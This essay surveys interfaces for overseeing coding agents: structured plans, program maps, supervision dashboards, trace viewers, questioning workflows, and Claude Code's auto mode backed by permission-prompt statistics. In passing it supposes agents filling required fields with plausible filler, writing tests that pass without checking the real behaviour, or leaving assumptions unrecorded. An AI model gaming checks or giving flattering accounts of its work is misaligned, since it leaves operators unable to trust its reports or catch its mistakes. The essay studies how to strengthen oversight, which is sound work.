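Felder and colleagues' tool, Waypoint, is an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The agent writes its plan as a Markdown file in the project folder, so the plan remains after the session ends. Special marks in the file identify assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria, and the extension displays each one as a separate entry.

The plan opens with the expected result and a list of what the agent will leave out. The agent then lists the code, documentation and outside systems it inspected, and the sources it could not reach. Listing unreachable sources could have helped the practitioner whose plan relied on a connection that a network restriction blocked. If the agent had listed the other team's wiki as unreachable, the practitioner would have had a reason to ask that team. But the agent can list only sources it knows about, so the list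 doesn't help with a restriction that nobody has written down.

The agent sorts its assumptions by the support it has for them. The examples here are invented for the bookmark site.

| Support | What the agent must provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in the project | The file and the relevant piece of code | The existing clean-up jobs run every night |
| Claimed by an outside source | The name of the source | The database can add an empty column without downtime |
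| To be tested later | A link to the acceptance criterion that will test it | Search ignores bookmarks that have a deletion date |
| Merely asserted | What will go wrong if it is false | No other program reads the bookmarks table |

If the agent did not see evidence for an assumption in the project, it must either link the assumption to a later test or describe what would happen if the assumption were wrong. An operator in a hurry can start with the unsupported assertions that would do the most damage if wrong. A prose plan could present all four examples as plain statements of fact.

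A decision entry records the chosen approach, the reason for it and the options the agent rejected. Claude Code's own instructions, by contrast, tell the agent to leave rejected options out of the final plan. The agent can also flag a decision that departs from the request, the existing code or common practice, or that affects something sensitive, such as a security boundary.

Agents make too many small choices to list them all, so Waypoint limits entries to choices that are new or break with convention. This filter is sensible, but it can leave out a conventional choice that is wrong for a particular operator. For example, emptying the Trash after a couple of weeks is common in software, so an agent might not record the 14-day period.

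The agent divides the work into phases, each ending with acceptance criteria, which are yes-or-no conditions the finished work must meet. If the agent can check a criterion itself, it must name the command or test and the expected result. It leaves a criterion to a person only when no reliable automatic check exists, as with the look of a page, and it cannot mark that criterion as complete. If one of its own checks fails during implementation, it must give a reason before overriding the failure.

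A plan has two readers, the operator and the agent that carries it out. Waypoint therefore puts lists of edits, commands and other details for the agent in sections that stay folded until someone opens them. The operator sees a short document, while the agent receives the complete text. The agent links to existing code instead of copying it into the plan. Clicking a link opens the code beside the plan, so the operator can compare a claim with its evidence.

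In Waypoint, assumptions, decisions and criteria keep the same identifiers when the agent revises the plan. Someone who objected to decision D2 in the first version can look for D2 in the second, which is easier than looking for item 3 in a plan where several lists start at 1. After each round of review, Waypoint saves a read-only copy of the plan with the operator's comments and the request sent back to the agent.

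### How the agent looks for unstated premises

When the operator starts Waypoint, the agent loads a file of instructions for writing such a plan. As in Claude Code's plan mode, the plan is the only project file the agent may write at this stage. The agent identifies where the change will connect to other parts of the program, notes what it cannot inspect and designs the implementation. If it can't settle a choice from the code, it asks the operator.

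When the draft is complete, the agent rereads it twice. In the first reading, an extraction pass, it looks for premises that the draft relies on but never states. For example, the bookmark plan leaves the search code unchanged, which makes sense only if search reads directly from the database. The agent should record that premise as its own entry.

In the second reading, the compression pass, the agent reads the visible part of the plan as the operator would and keeps only what the operator needs to judge the scope, premises, decisions and commitments. It moves the remaining detail into folded sections and replaces copied code with links. This pass has to come after the extraction pass because shortening can remove the words that reveal a premise. For example, applying Pocock's rules to the bookmark plan removed its reason for leaving search unchanged.

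Both passes share a weakness because the agent is checking its own draft. It can find a premise that left some trace in the text, but it may still misunderstand the program the same way it did when it wrote the plan. The researchers working on xv6 gave their status document to a fresh agent partly for this reason, and questioned that agent themselves.

### When the operator leaves an entry alone

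An operator can comment on any passage or on the whole plan, reject an assumption or decision, edit the text directly, and add or remove acceptance criteria. Waypoint combines these changes and comments into one request for the agent to revise the plan.

Waypoint treats any assumption or decision that the operator doesn't reject as accepted. If every entry needed its own approval, a plan with 15 entries would take 15 clicks. More confirmations don't necessarily make people more careful, and Felder and colleagues wanted to avoid recreating the habit of the practitioner who pressed Enter without reading.

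The disadvantage is that an entry the operator read and agreed with looks the same as one they never noticed. The saved plan may later seem to show that someone approved the 14 days, although nobody considered them. When 16 developers tried Waypoint, the researchers counted 67 interventions and recorded no direct rejection of an assumption or decision, though some of the 56 comments may have questioned one.

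As a compromise, the software could ask for an explicit answer only when an assumption has no support or a decision would be hard to reverse. It could also warn the operator about entries that never appeared on the screen, since the operator can't have read those. Felder and colleagues already had Waypoint log how long each section was visible for their study, though visibility doesn't prove that anyone read an entry.

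Felder and colleagues argue that operators should approve a particular proposal on its stated terms and evidence, and approve it again if those change. They call this justified delegation, as opposed to general trust in the agent. Giving each decision a fixed identifier would help, because software could then flag that decision D2, for example, has changed to 30 days. But if the operator never read D2, their original approval is still little evidence of whether they agree with it.

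### The bookmark plan as records

Here is the opening section's plan for deleting and restoring bookmarks, rewritten in roughly Waypoint's format:

> **Scope.** Users can delete a bookmark and restore it from a Trash page. This plan leaves out a Trash for whole lists.
>
> **Inspected:** the delete endpoint, the list queries and the existing clean-up jobs. **Not inspected:** the search code and the privacy policy.
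>
> **Assumption A1.** Search reads directly from the database, so the search code can stay as it is. *Support:* none yet; C1 will test it.
>
> **Assumption A2.** No other program reads the bookmarks table. *Support:* none. *If false:* the other program will go on showing deleted bookmarks.
>
> **Decision D1.** Mark a deleted bookmark with a date and keep the row. *Reason:* restoring it only means clearing the date. *Rejected:* moving the row to a separate table, which would make it harder to restore tags and lists.
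>
> **Decision D2.** Remove bookmarks permanently after 14 days in the Trash. *Reason:* the Trash would otherwise keep growing. *Rejected:* 30 days; no automatic removal. *Flag:* not part of the request, and users can't undo it.
>
> **Open question Q1.** Who may restore a bookmark that another member deleted from a shared list?
>
> **Criterion C1 (agent).** Delete a bookmark, then search for its title. Expected result: no match.
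>
> **Criterion C2 (agent).** Run the full test suite and the type checker. Expected result: no errors.
>
> **Criterion C3 (operator).** The Trash page makes clear which bookmarks came from shared lists.
>
> *Folded details for the agent: migration, endpoint, list queries, Trash page, nightly job, tests.*

All three points that were easy to miss now have their own entries. The operator can also see that the agent never read the search code, which the prose plan left unclear. C1 lets the agent discover its mistake even if the operator knows nothing about search indexes. A2 was an unstated premise of the prose plan, which didn't mention other programs. The extraction pass exists to catch this kind of premise.

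Q1 is an addition to the format. Felder and colleagues describe separate entries for assumptions and decisions but none for open questions, because the agent should ask those during planning and write the answers into the plan. That works if the agent notices the question, but otherwise the plan may contain only a Restore button, as the prose version did.

The records are nearly twice as long as the prose plan, even with the agent's instructions folded away. They also make it harder to understand how the feature works. The operator has to combine D1 and D2 with details from the folded section to find out what happens after a user presses Delete.

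Separate entries can also hide how one choice affects another. Fourteen days may be long enough for someone to recover their own bookmark, but if another member deletes a shared bookmark just after they leave for a three-week holiday, it will be gone before they return, whatever the answer to Q1. The prose plan didn't mention this either, though it put shared lists and the 14-day limit in neighbouring sentences. An operator who judges D2 and Q1 separately could find both entries reasonable and miss the problem.

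The example also favors the format because it includes every entry the operator needs. A real agent that was confident about search might have left out A1 or listed it as something it had seen in the project.

### Plans with required fields

Builder.io, a company that sells software development tools, offers a free planning command with a different kind of structure. In *Introducing /visual-plan*, Moore (2026) argues that free-form prose lets an agent leave out critical details without anyone noticing. The command therefore has the agent build parts of its plan from typed blocks, components with fixed fields. A block for a data model must include the keys and relations between tables. A block for an endpoint, an address where the program accepts requests, must specify how the program checks who is calling. If the agent hasn't worked this out, Moore writes, the field stays "conspicuously blank".

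The blocks are in an MDX file, which is Markdown with interactive components, and the team can store the file alongside its code. Agent-Native, the app that displays these plans, includes a validator that checks a plan against the required structure and lists each fault and its exact location. For example, it can report that the first item of the second block is missing an identifier. The agent or operator can then fix a malformed plan before anyone reviews it.

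An operator who sees a blank field in a plan can tell that the agent doesn't know something. But if the software rejects plans with blank fields, the easiest way for the agent to proceed is to write something plausible, and the operator loses that warning. A required field would work better if it accepted "unknown" as an answer.

Typed blocks would help with only part of the bookmark plan. Restoring a bookmark needs an endpoint, and the agent would have to specify in that endpoint's block who may use it. That should raise the question of whether one member of a shared list may restore a bookmark that another deleted. But the agent could satisfy the requirement by filling in "signed-in users" without deciding this. The data-model block would show the new `deletedAt` column, but not that the agent had guessed about search.

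The blocks that Moore describes hold parts of the planned program, while Waypoint's entries hold the agent's premises and choices. Builder.io handles assumptions in ordinary text. According to Tessl's *visual-plan*, a public copy of Builder.io's instructions to the agent, the agent should state an assumption explicitly and continue unless the ambiguity would change the design. The instructions call for a "prose-first" document, with typed blocks beside the text they support. Unresolved questions go into a single form at the end, each with a recommended default.

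They also tell the agent to settle first the choices that would be hard to reverse, such as how the data is structured and who owns it. For high-stakes plans, the agent can start a second, sceptical agent that looks for important decisions the first one made implicitly or forgot to make. It fixes clear mistakes and refers matters of judgement to the operator. This addresses the weakness of having an agent reread its own draft, but it roughly doubles the cost of producing the plan, so Builder.io leaves it off by default. The reviewer also works only from the finished plan, so it might ask how search learns about deletions but wouldn't look for the answer in the code.

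Moore acknowledges that heavy planning gets in the way when someone is experimenting or working closely with the agent, and recommends these plans for long tasks that the agent does alone. The post gives no measurements of whether operators find more mistakes when they use the plans.

### Plans as web pages

An operator can get some of the same benefits without a special format by asking for the plan as a web page. The page might have a table of proposed actions with the file and reason for each, a view of the project's structure before and after the change, and separate sections for risks and open questions. Any agent that can write HTML can produce such a page.

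Thariq Shihipar, an engineering lead on the Claude Code team, prefers HTML to Markdown for plans and many other documents. In remarks quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Lead* (2026), Shihipar reports trouble reading Markdown files longer than about a hundred lines. Shihipar also wanted to stay involved in Claude's choices but was "reading plans less closely" as Claude took on more work, and web pages helped. Shihipar sends weekly status updates to a manager as HTML too, because they are more likely to be read, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *HTML is the new Markdown*.

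This admission from someone on the team that makes Claude Code supports the critics' claim that even expert users stop reading long plans. It is weaker evidence for the remedy, because Shihipar describes feeling "much more in the loop", which could mean catching more mistakes or just enjoying the page more.

Web pages do have one clear advantage when an operator has to compare options. *The unreasonable effectiveness of HTML*, Shihipar's gallery of 20 sample pages, includes three for exploration and planning. Shihipar recommends having the agent set out several directions side by side, so that a person can point to one instead of remembering three long descriptions. For the bookmark site, a page could show a Trash that empties after 14 days beside one that the user empties by hand. Willison (2026) had asked for most things in Markdown since GPT-4, which could process so little text at once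 that Markdown's brevity mattered. Shihipar's article made Willison reconsider, because HTML can include diagrams, interactive controls and links within the page.

InfoQ also reports that other developers object to HTML files because the source is harder to read, the model has to produce more output, and a generated page may contain unsafe code. They also say that two versions of an HTML file are harder to compare in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes. This last objection matters for plans because an operator who sends one back needs to see what the agent changed. Waypoint and Builder.io largely avoid the problem by storing plans as marked-up text and turning them into pages for display.

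In April, Anthropic released a preview called Ultraplan, which let operators open a plan in the browser and comment on individual sections (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic later removed it and now recommends ordinary plan mode or cloud sessions instead. *Ultraplan is no longer available* gives no specific reason for the removal, so the removal doesn't show that section comments failed.

Claude Code can still publish web pages, which Anthropic calls artifacts. Anthropic's *Share session output as artifacts* suggests using them to show several implementation options side by side, and colleagues in the same organisation can comment on the page. However, artifacts are awkward to use in plan mode, because Claude Code asks for permission before it first publishes each page and won't reply to comments that colleagues send it until the operator leaves plan mode and asks it to.

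A web page also doesn't require the agent to include any particular information. The agent can list three harmless items under "Risks" and leave out the search index, and the page will look complete. If the operator wants to know what the agent assumed and on what basis, they have to ask for that in the prompt.

### Whether labels only rearrange the text

Nadeem's users already had a structured document and didn't want to read it. A sceptic could argue that Waypoint only puts the same machine-written sentences in boxes with headings, and for some entries this is fair. An agent can invent a reason for choosing 14 days as easily in a field marked "Reason" as in a paragraph, and the label may make the choice look more carefully considered than it was.

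When a record calls for evidence, the agent has to add something the operator can check. For example, the claim that search reads from the database is more useful with a link to the code, whoever wrote the claim. Felder and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, while sources could help them judge when to rely on it. This suggests that the link should be more prominent than the explanation.

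Software can reject an assumption with no stated support, confirm that the file the agent named exists, and check that a promised test appears among the acceptance criteria. But it cannot easily tell whether the file supports the claim. Suppose the agent lists assumption A1 as seen in the project and links to the code that receives search requests. If that code only passes each request on to a separate index, the entry would be wrong even though it meets every formal requirement.

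Required fields help even less when the agent never creates an entry. A rule that every plan must contain at least one assumption would mostly produce filler, because the agent could satisfy it with something trivial, such as that the database is running. Without the rule, an empty list could mean either that the agent checked everything or that it didn't notice the assumptions it was making.

Tests depend less on how the agent describes its own knowledge. If search does use a separate index that ignores deletion dates, C1 will fail no matter how confidently the agent worded A1. But the test has to use the site's real search box. If the agent writes a test that queries the database directly, C1 will pass even though deleted bookmarks still turn up in search.

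## Views of the program and of many agents at work

An agent can list only the assumptions it notices, so another proposal is to show the operator the program itself, with the agent's changes marked, and each agent's current status. The operator can then see what an agent did even if it described its intentions badly.

### How Vibe-GUIDE maps a program

In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) describe a coding tool that puts a map of the program beside the usual chat. Like some defenders of plan mode, they worry that developers gradually lose their understanding of a program as agents change it.

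The map consists of boxes joined by arrows. Each box is a module, a part of the program defined by what it does rather than which files it is in. Clicking a box opens its features, and each arrow has a label such as "feeds into". A map of the bookmark site might have an arrow from saved bookmarks to search. An operator who followed it might ask how search is updated when a bookmark is deleted, a question the prose plan gave them little reason to ask.

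A separate model draws the map, so the map doesn't depend on the coding agent's account of its work. The tool sends all the project's files to this model, which returns the modules, features and relationships, and the files and functions that belong to each. The tool instructs the model to return at most eight modules to keep the map readable. A setting called Focus Mode draws a more detailed map around the modules involved in a recent request, and the developer can keep any of the smaller boxes on the main map.

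While the agent reads or edits a file, the module containing that file blinks. The changed modules stay highlighted until the developer's next request, and a tracker lists each box or arrow that the agent added, modified or removed. The drawing model updates the map from the new code and uses the previous version to keep unaffected parts the same where possible.

Developers can also use the map to ask questions about the program. In the researchers' invented example, Ana takes over an expense tracker that treats two payments as one if they have the same date and amount. She asks why, and the tool names the module responsible and shows a numbered three-step path on the map. Ana opens the module, reads a card that explains the rule, and describes the fix she wants, though she could also have asked the agent for suggestions. The agent uses the selected module to identify which part of the program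 she means, and the chat keeps a copy of her request.

### What the Vibe-GUIDE study found

Chou and colleagues randomly assigned eight developers to the full tool and eight to the same tool without the map. All 16 worked on a copy of Python-Markdown, which converts Markdown text into web pages. They were asked to add numbered callout boxes, then turn the boxes into panels, and then merge the panels with the table of contents, with 15 minutes for each task. Afterward they answered questions about how the program worked.

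Everyone passed all the acceptance tests in time but understood little of the features they had built. On questions about those features, the median score was 6 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it.

The two groups seemed to understand different things, though each earned 44 points in total on these questions. The map group earned 37 points for knowing how parts of the program relate and 7 for knowing where particular code is, while the other group earned 27 and 17. Knowing the relationships is arguably more useful, because a quick search can find a forgotten location. But participants could consult their version of the tool during the test, so the map group may have read some answers off the screen. With eight people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

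The clearest difference was in speed. The map group slowed down by a median of only 0.4 minutes between the first and later tasks, while the other group took 4.5 minutes longer. If each person in one group were paired with each person in the other, the one without the map would have slowed down more in about nine in ten pairs. This corresponds to a Cliff's delta of 0.80 in the map's favour (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.95), where 0 would mean no difference. The researchers examined many measures and hadn't planned this comparison, so they treat it as a result for a later study to check.

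Participants mostly used the map to look around and the chat to give instructions. Of their 47 requests to the agent, 43 began in the chat, and one person made the other four. Another participant said that when a change affected several stages, it wasn't clear which box to start from.

All eight participants who used the map admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. The map marked changed modules after 19 requests, but participants opened or searched for a marked module before moving on in only nine of those cases. They reported slightly less trust in the agent than the other group, with a median of 17 against 18 on a scale that ends at 20. They may have been more cautious, or they may have wanted information that the map didn't provide. One participant wanted diffs, which list the changed lines, and another wanted to write tests that the agent couldn't see.

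Every attempt passed, so the study can't show whether the map helps people catch an agent's mistakes. Participants in both groups described pasting the task description straight into the chat, which they could do without understanding the program. It is also unclear how well the map would work for a large program, since all the code has to fit into one request to the drawing model and the map is limited to about eight boxes.

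### Relevant visibility

Chou and colleagues argue that good oversight depends more on showing people the information they need when they need it than on showing them more of what the agent does. They cite an earlier study of code completion, in which software suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers made faster and better-targeted edits when the software highlighted the parts of a suggestion that they would probably have to edit. Highlighting based on the probability the model had assigned to each part did not have this effect.

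Vibe-GUIDE applies this idea by leaving most of the code off the map and marking only the modules the agent touches. What is relevant depends on the task, though. The map helps someone see what else a change might affect, but someone looking for a faulty line needs the file and function. The study compared the map with no map, so it doesn't show whether a selective display works better than a fuller one.

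### Displays for several agents

An operator running several agents also has to decide which one to look at. In *Agents Need Supervision Surfaces*, Crosley argues that chat is good for giving instructions but poor for supervision, because the operator has to scroll through everything to find the part that needs a decision. Crosley proposes seven displays and controls instead. The examples here are invented for the bookmark site.

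| Display | What the operator can find out or do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run queue | Which agents need attention | The agent building the Trash page has a question |
| State panel | What phase each agent is in | Another agent is running its tests |
| Approval queue | Which actions need permission | An agent wants to change the live database |
| Trace timeline | What happened, and in what order | The agent changed the list queries, then fixed a failed test |
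| Evidence panel | What supports the result | A test deleted a bookmark and restored it |
| Recovery controls | Pause, retry or undo work | Undo the change to the list queries |
| Review packet | Accept the result or send it back | The changes, the test results and anything still unverified |

Crosley says the run queue should show "attention, not activity". A failed formatting check on a draft shouldn't look as urgent as a fault on the live site. The agent could read files without telling anyone, while the software would group moderately risky actions for later review and interrupt the operator only for the most serious. Each request for approval would include the exact action, its target, its likely effect and the agent's reason. Crosley reports no test of these displays, but the list is a useful standard for comparing products.

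By late 2026, the main coding tools had many of these features. Claude Code's agent view, still a research preview, lists sessions that are ready for review or need input above those that are working or completed, according to Anthropic's *Agent view*. The operator can select a session to see the exact question it is waiting on and reply without opening the full conversation. But if the agent is asking for permission, the operator must open the session to answer.

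Visual Studio Code lists sessions from several companies' agents together, with their status and file changes, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent sessions in VS Code*. An inbox mode lets the operator dismiss or postpone items. OpenAI's Codex app notifies the operator when a task finishes or needs approval. According to OpenAI's *Codex app features*, a sidebar can show the agent's plan, sources, output files and a summary, and a separate pane shows the changed lines.

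Some tools try to give the operator better evidence than the agent's own account. Cursor's cloud agents produce demonstrations and screenshots of their work. Agents in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, produce screenshots and browser recordings so that people don't have to scroll through every action. A recording of someone restoring a bookmark is good evidence that the restore button works, but it can't show that the permissions for using it are correct.

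Status displays can be wrong. In November 2026, users of Cursor's forum discussed a status dot that still indicated a need for input after the chat had finished. In Claude Code, a small model writes the one-line summary of each session, so an operator who reads only the list relies on those summaries being accurate. Claude Code also groups finished, failed and stopped sessions under "Completed", so the operator has to tell them apart by their icons.

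Operators can also have an agent build a display. In GitHub's *How canvases make agentic workflows visible, steerable, and cost-efficient*, Ayan Gupta describes one for updating old Java programs. It shows which stage the work has reached, what is blocking it and what needs approval. Building it cost about 3,000 AI credits, the units in which GitHub charges for agents' work, so Gupta recommends such displays mainly for work that a team repeats. Jacklyn Carroll, also at GitHub, used a one-sentence prompt to get an interactive diagram of how a program's parts fit together, much like Vibe-GUIDE's map.

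Even a good list of sessions may not help the operator understand the work as a whole. In *Human-Agent Interaction Is Becoming the Bottleneck*, Haldar complains that agents do an enormous amount of work in a day but leave their user struggling to say what it achieved overall. Haldar built a tool that shows sessions from every project in one place and uses it daily, but still wants a paragraph or two of plain prose at the top.

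### Finding facts in an agent's trace

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display helps people find information in a trace, the record of an agent's steps and stated reasons. Their tool shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Clicking a desk opens separate views of the agent's actions, the time each part took, its commands and its files.

Eight people each answered questions about two traces, one in AgentGUI and one in the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent that produced the traces. One trace recorded the agent training an image classifier, and the other recorded it improving a prompt for answering medical questions. Each trace had 14 or 15 questions about things like what the agent did, how it spent its time and which files it produced. The researchers varied which tool people used first and told them where to find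 the relevant information.

Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, a 38% reduction. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one person's dashboard score of 50% accounts for part of the gap. Both tools contained the same categories of information, so the results suggest that the arrangement made a difference. But the test was small, and participants only looked up answers to specific questions. An operator reviewing an agent's work has to think of the questions, and may not ask about an assumption that turns out to be wrong.

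AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a second model that turns the task into a list of criteria and checks the trace and files against them. It either marks the work as solved or sends the agent back with corrections. In a test with simulated patient records, one round of this review raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one small model and from 92% to 98% for the largest model tested. The researchers' scoring program checked only whether the agent had produced the required files, so a "complete" task could still contain wrong figures.

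### Changes without reasons

Suppose an agent had written the faulty rule in Ana's expense tracker. The rule treats two payments with the same date and amount as one payment that the bank listed twice, so someone who buys two train tickets at the same price on the same day will lose one from their records.

Vibe-GUIDE's map would highlight the module that detects duplicates. A status board would list the task as completed and all tests as passing, since the agent wrote the tests from the same assumption. Both displays would look the same if the agent had correctly compared the bank's transaction numbers instead. An operator who opened the right card on the map might read the rule and object to it, but nothing would show that this card deserved more attention than the others, or that the agent had guessed. Ana found the rule because she already knew about the bug.

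Crosley's displays include some reasons. A request for approval gives the agent's reason for wanting to take an action, and the timeline shows why it changed course, for example after a failed test. Neither would explain why the agent compares two payments, because the comparison needs no approval and no test would fail. Crosley argues that operators need evidence such as test results and command output, but not the model's private reasoning. In this case, that evidence could show that the code does what the agent intended, but not that the intention is wrong.

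Each commit, or saved set of changes, by GitHub's Copilot cloud agent links to a log of the agent's reasoning and tool use, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. A reviewer who doubts the duplicate rule can look in the log for the agent's reason for choosing it. But the reviewer first has to notice that the rule is doubtful, and the agent may never have written down its reason.

Chou and colleagues acknowledge that their map shows where a change happened but not why. They suggest linking it to the agent's plan, conversation or description of the change, and eventually to the tests and unresolved decisions behind the change. Separate assumption records like Waypoint's would also be useful to link. If the agent had recorded the assumption, clicking the highlighted module could then open an entry showing that it had assumed matching payments were duplicates and had found no evidence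 for this.

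## The case for deciding in conversation and showing less

The operator has to go and look at maps, status boards and lists of assumptions. On the third main position, the agent should instead work by itself until it reaches a choice that only the operator can make, then ask about it. The operator would not read a long plan or a full set of records, and should have fewer questions to answer as models improve.

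### Nadeem's alternative to the plan

After users ignored the long specs in her app, Nadeem decided she should have designed a process that improves people's understanding. In her view, planning, approving and then executing suited earlier agents because mistakes had much worse consequences then. Agents can now test their own work and change course. The last part of her essay, in Jiqizhixin's translation, describes a loop in which the agent and the person understand, act, check, clarify, adjust and act again.

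On the bookmark site, the agent might add the deletion date, delete a test bookmark and search for it. If the bookmark still turned up, the agent would discover the separate search index and fix the problem without asking anyone. It would then ask the owner who may restore a bookmark from a shared list, since testing can't answer that. The owner could try the new Trash page before answering.

In this version the operator never hears about the wrong assumption and doesn't need to. But this works only if the agent runs the search, and an agent that is confident about how search works has little reason to run it.

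Nadeem also thinks that the AI, rather than the user, should judge whether a task needs planning. She suggests that a simple chat that plans when necessary might have been enough, but she doesn't think it solves the larger problem of understanding a system that keeps changing, which gets harder as people go from five agents to hundreds. Nobody can read every conversation or ask for an explanation of every change, so agents need to find the few places that most deserve attention and give people enough context to make that attention useful.

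She doesn't say how an agent would find those places. One attempt is "You should know", an optional side agent that Anthropic added to Claude Code in autumn 2026. It flags things that the operator or Claude might miss.

Some developers who want to see less also want to talk less. In *N things I believe about coding with LLMs*, Jeff (2026) advises operators to be clear about the outcome, type a single prompt and let the agent work for as long as possible. Jeff writes, "If you find yourself deep in conversation, you've already lost." Jeff relies on tests and automatic code checks to guide the agent, and thinks a wrong plan shows up faster in the code than in a written description. This is plausible when the mistake is in the code the agent wrote, but the bookmark plan's mistake about search would be in code the agent did not change.

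### One question at a time

Matt Pocock, who recommended the two rules for short plans, also wrote grill-me, a few lines of instructions that an operator can load into an agent. The instructions tell the agent to interview the user about every aspect of a plan until they both understand it the same way. The agent must follow each branch of decisions and work out how the decisions depend on one another. It asks one question at a time and recommends an answer to each.

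Takeuchi used grill-me instead of plan mode to build a personal app for tracking subscriptions. When the agent asked which framework to use for the app's screens, it recommended Next.js, gave its reasons and listed three alternatives. It then pointed out that Next.js was more than a single-user app needed. In plan mode, Takeuchi would have received a plan with the choice already made.

The questions were also useful after coding had begun. At first the app treated every subscription as either active or cancelled. While building it, Takeuchi realised that people also pause subscriptions, for example by suspending a gym membership for two months. With plan mode, Takeuchi would just have told the agent to add a paused status. The grill-me questions also covered whether the app should count paused subscriptions towards the monthly total, send reminders about them, and reactivate them automatically.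 Takeuchi answered no to all three, the last because users might think the app had restarted their payments.

Takeuchi kept the answers in eight architecture decision records, short files that each give the context, the decision and its consequences. When Takeuchi proposes a change, the agent consults them to check it against earlier decisions. In a simpler approach, Claude Code's extension for Visual Studio Code has, according to Anthropic, kept each question together with the operator's answer in the conversation since 30 September 2026.

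These records resemble Waypoint's decision entries, but Waypoint counts an entry as accepted when the operator leaves it alone, while a grill-me record starts from an answer someone gave. The recommended answers weaken this advantage, because a tired person can reply "yes" to the seventeenth question as automatically as Felder and colleagues' participant pressed Enter. The log also contains only what came up in the conversation, so if the agent never asked about search, its assumption about search would be missing.

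Takeuchi spent 40 minutes answering about 20 questions for a small personal app. That is much longer than anyone would spend reading the bookmark plan, so grill-me gives the operator less to read but not necessarily less work. Takeuchi also warns that team members may give different answers and end up with conflicting records, and that good decisions don't guarantee good code.

### Asking during the work

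*Plan mode is a crutch*, an essay by Graphcoder, which sells a coding tool, argues that plan mode makes the operator decide everything at once at the worst time, before the work begins, when they know the least about how it will turn out. Awkward cases appear during implementation, when the agent has stopped asking questions.

The essay models the operator's attention as a channel that can handle at most C decisions in a given time. Changing the subject reduces this capacity to C / (1 + αs), where α is the fraction of questions that change the subject and s is the overhead of each change. If s is 0.5, the operator has about 67% of the capacity left when every question changes the subject, and about 86% when every third question does. Graphcoder therefore recommends asking all the questions about logins before any about the database. While one agent builds the first part, the system researches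 the next part and asks about it, so it has the answer when the first part is finished.

Graphcoder did not measure α or s, so the formula only restates the argument. Grouping questions by subject is sensible anyway. The claim about timing is less certain, because some decisions are as easy before the work as during it. One is the essay's own example, a choice between two common ways of keeping users signed in, which its imaginary operator settles in three words. Other decisions, such as how the Trash should treat shared lists, are easier with the page on the screen. Graphcoder also assumes that the operator's attention would otherwise be wasted while the agent works, but many people use an agent so that they can do something else. The essay concedes that planning first keeps the work coherent.

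The idea that a plan can't settle everything in advance is much older than coding agents. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a study of how people communicate with machines, Suchman (1985) opposed the view that plans prescribe action at any level of detail. She compared a plan to a map and called the plan "a simplification or sketch of action". A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can also see the terrain. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Lucy Suchman* quotes another of her examples, of a canoeist planning a route through rapids. The plan helps the canoeist start from a good position, but it doesn't get the canoe through.

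Comparing a plan to a map explains why a plan is more useful to some operators than to others. Someone who knows the program can relate the plan to it, but a newcomer has only the plan, and Suchman notes that nobody can tell how a map corresponds to the ground just by looking at the map. This is a reason to let people look at the program while they decide and to let the plan change, but not a reason to go without a plan.

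*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a research system along these lines for scientists who search and summarise papers. The agent proposes a list of steps in the scientist's own document. The scientist can edit the steps and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. They run the steps gradually and can correct a result before moving on. For example, a scientist might add papers that the agent's search missed, run a step again, and rewrite the steps that follow.

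In a laboratory study, 16 researchers could steer the agent better with Cocoa than with a chat-based alternative, and found it just as easy to use. Seven others then used it in their own work for a week. The results support mixing planning with execution, but they count somewhat against Nadeem's preference for chat. Researchers using Cocoa could see the plan throughout and change it at any point. A partial list of papers is also probably easier to inspect than an unfinished program.

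### Fewer approvals and longer tasks

Claude Code already shows operators less than it used to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode, a second model checks actions that the operator would otherwise approve. On 28 September, Anthropic extended this default to terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan and provider, unless the operator or their organisation has set another mode.

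Anthropic's main argument is that people approve 97% of permission prompts, many of them probably by reflex. In an experiment it commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a routine one. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own projects. But the decline is what one would expect if each prompt makes people pay less attention to the next.

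Auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the operator's environment. It replaces approval of individual actions, and it doesn't check whether the agent understood the request. Writing code that will delete bookmarks after 14 days is an ordinary file edit, so auto mode probably wouldn't stop it.

The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A rejection can mean that the operator found a wrong assumption, wanted a simpler approach or had a new idea, so not every rejection is a caught error. Still, the 39% figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that all operators approve plans without checking them. If people respond to plans and ignore permission prompts, a company that wants to interrupt them less should reduce permission prompts first, as Anthropic did. Plan mode remains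 available, and *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) still recommends it for large restructuring work and unfamiliar code. Anthropic advises people to review Claude's actions when a change to a live system could do serious harm.

Agents can also work for longer without help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. This length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are largely software.

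An agent that can finish a day's work alone needs less step-by-step instruction, and stopping it for approval every few minutes wastes more of its capability. But METR's result is little evidence of whether the agent knows what a particular operator wants, because METR has to define success before it can score a task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also cautions that progress may have been slower where correctness is harder to verify. Longer tasks also contain more choices. If an agent settles two questions without asking for each hour the task would take a person, it makes two such choices in a one-hour task and 16 in an eight-hour task.

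### Whether agents know when to ask

Deciding in conversation works only if the agent notices which choices the operator should make. Researchers test this by removing information from a task, giving the complete version to another model that plays the user, and checking whether the agent asks for what is missing.

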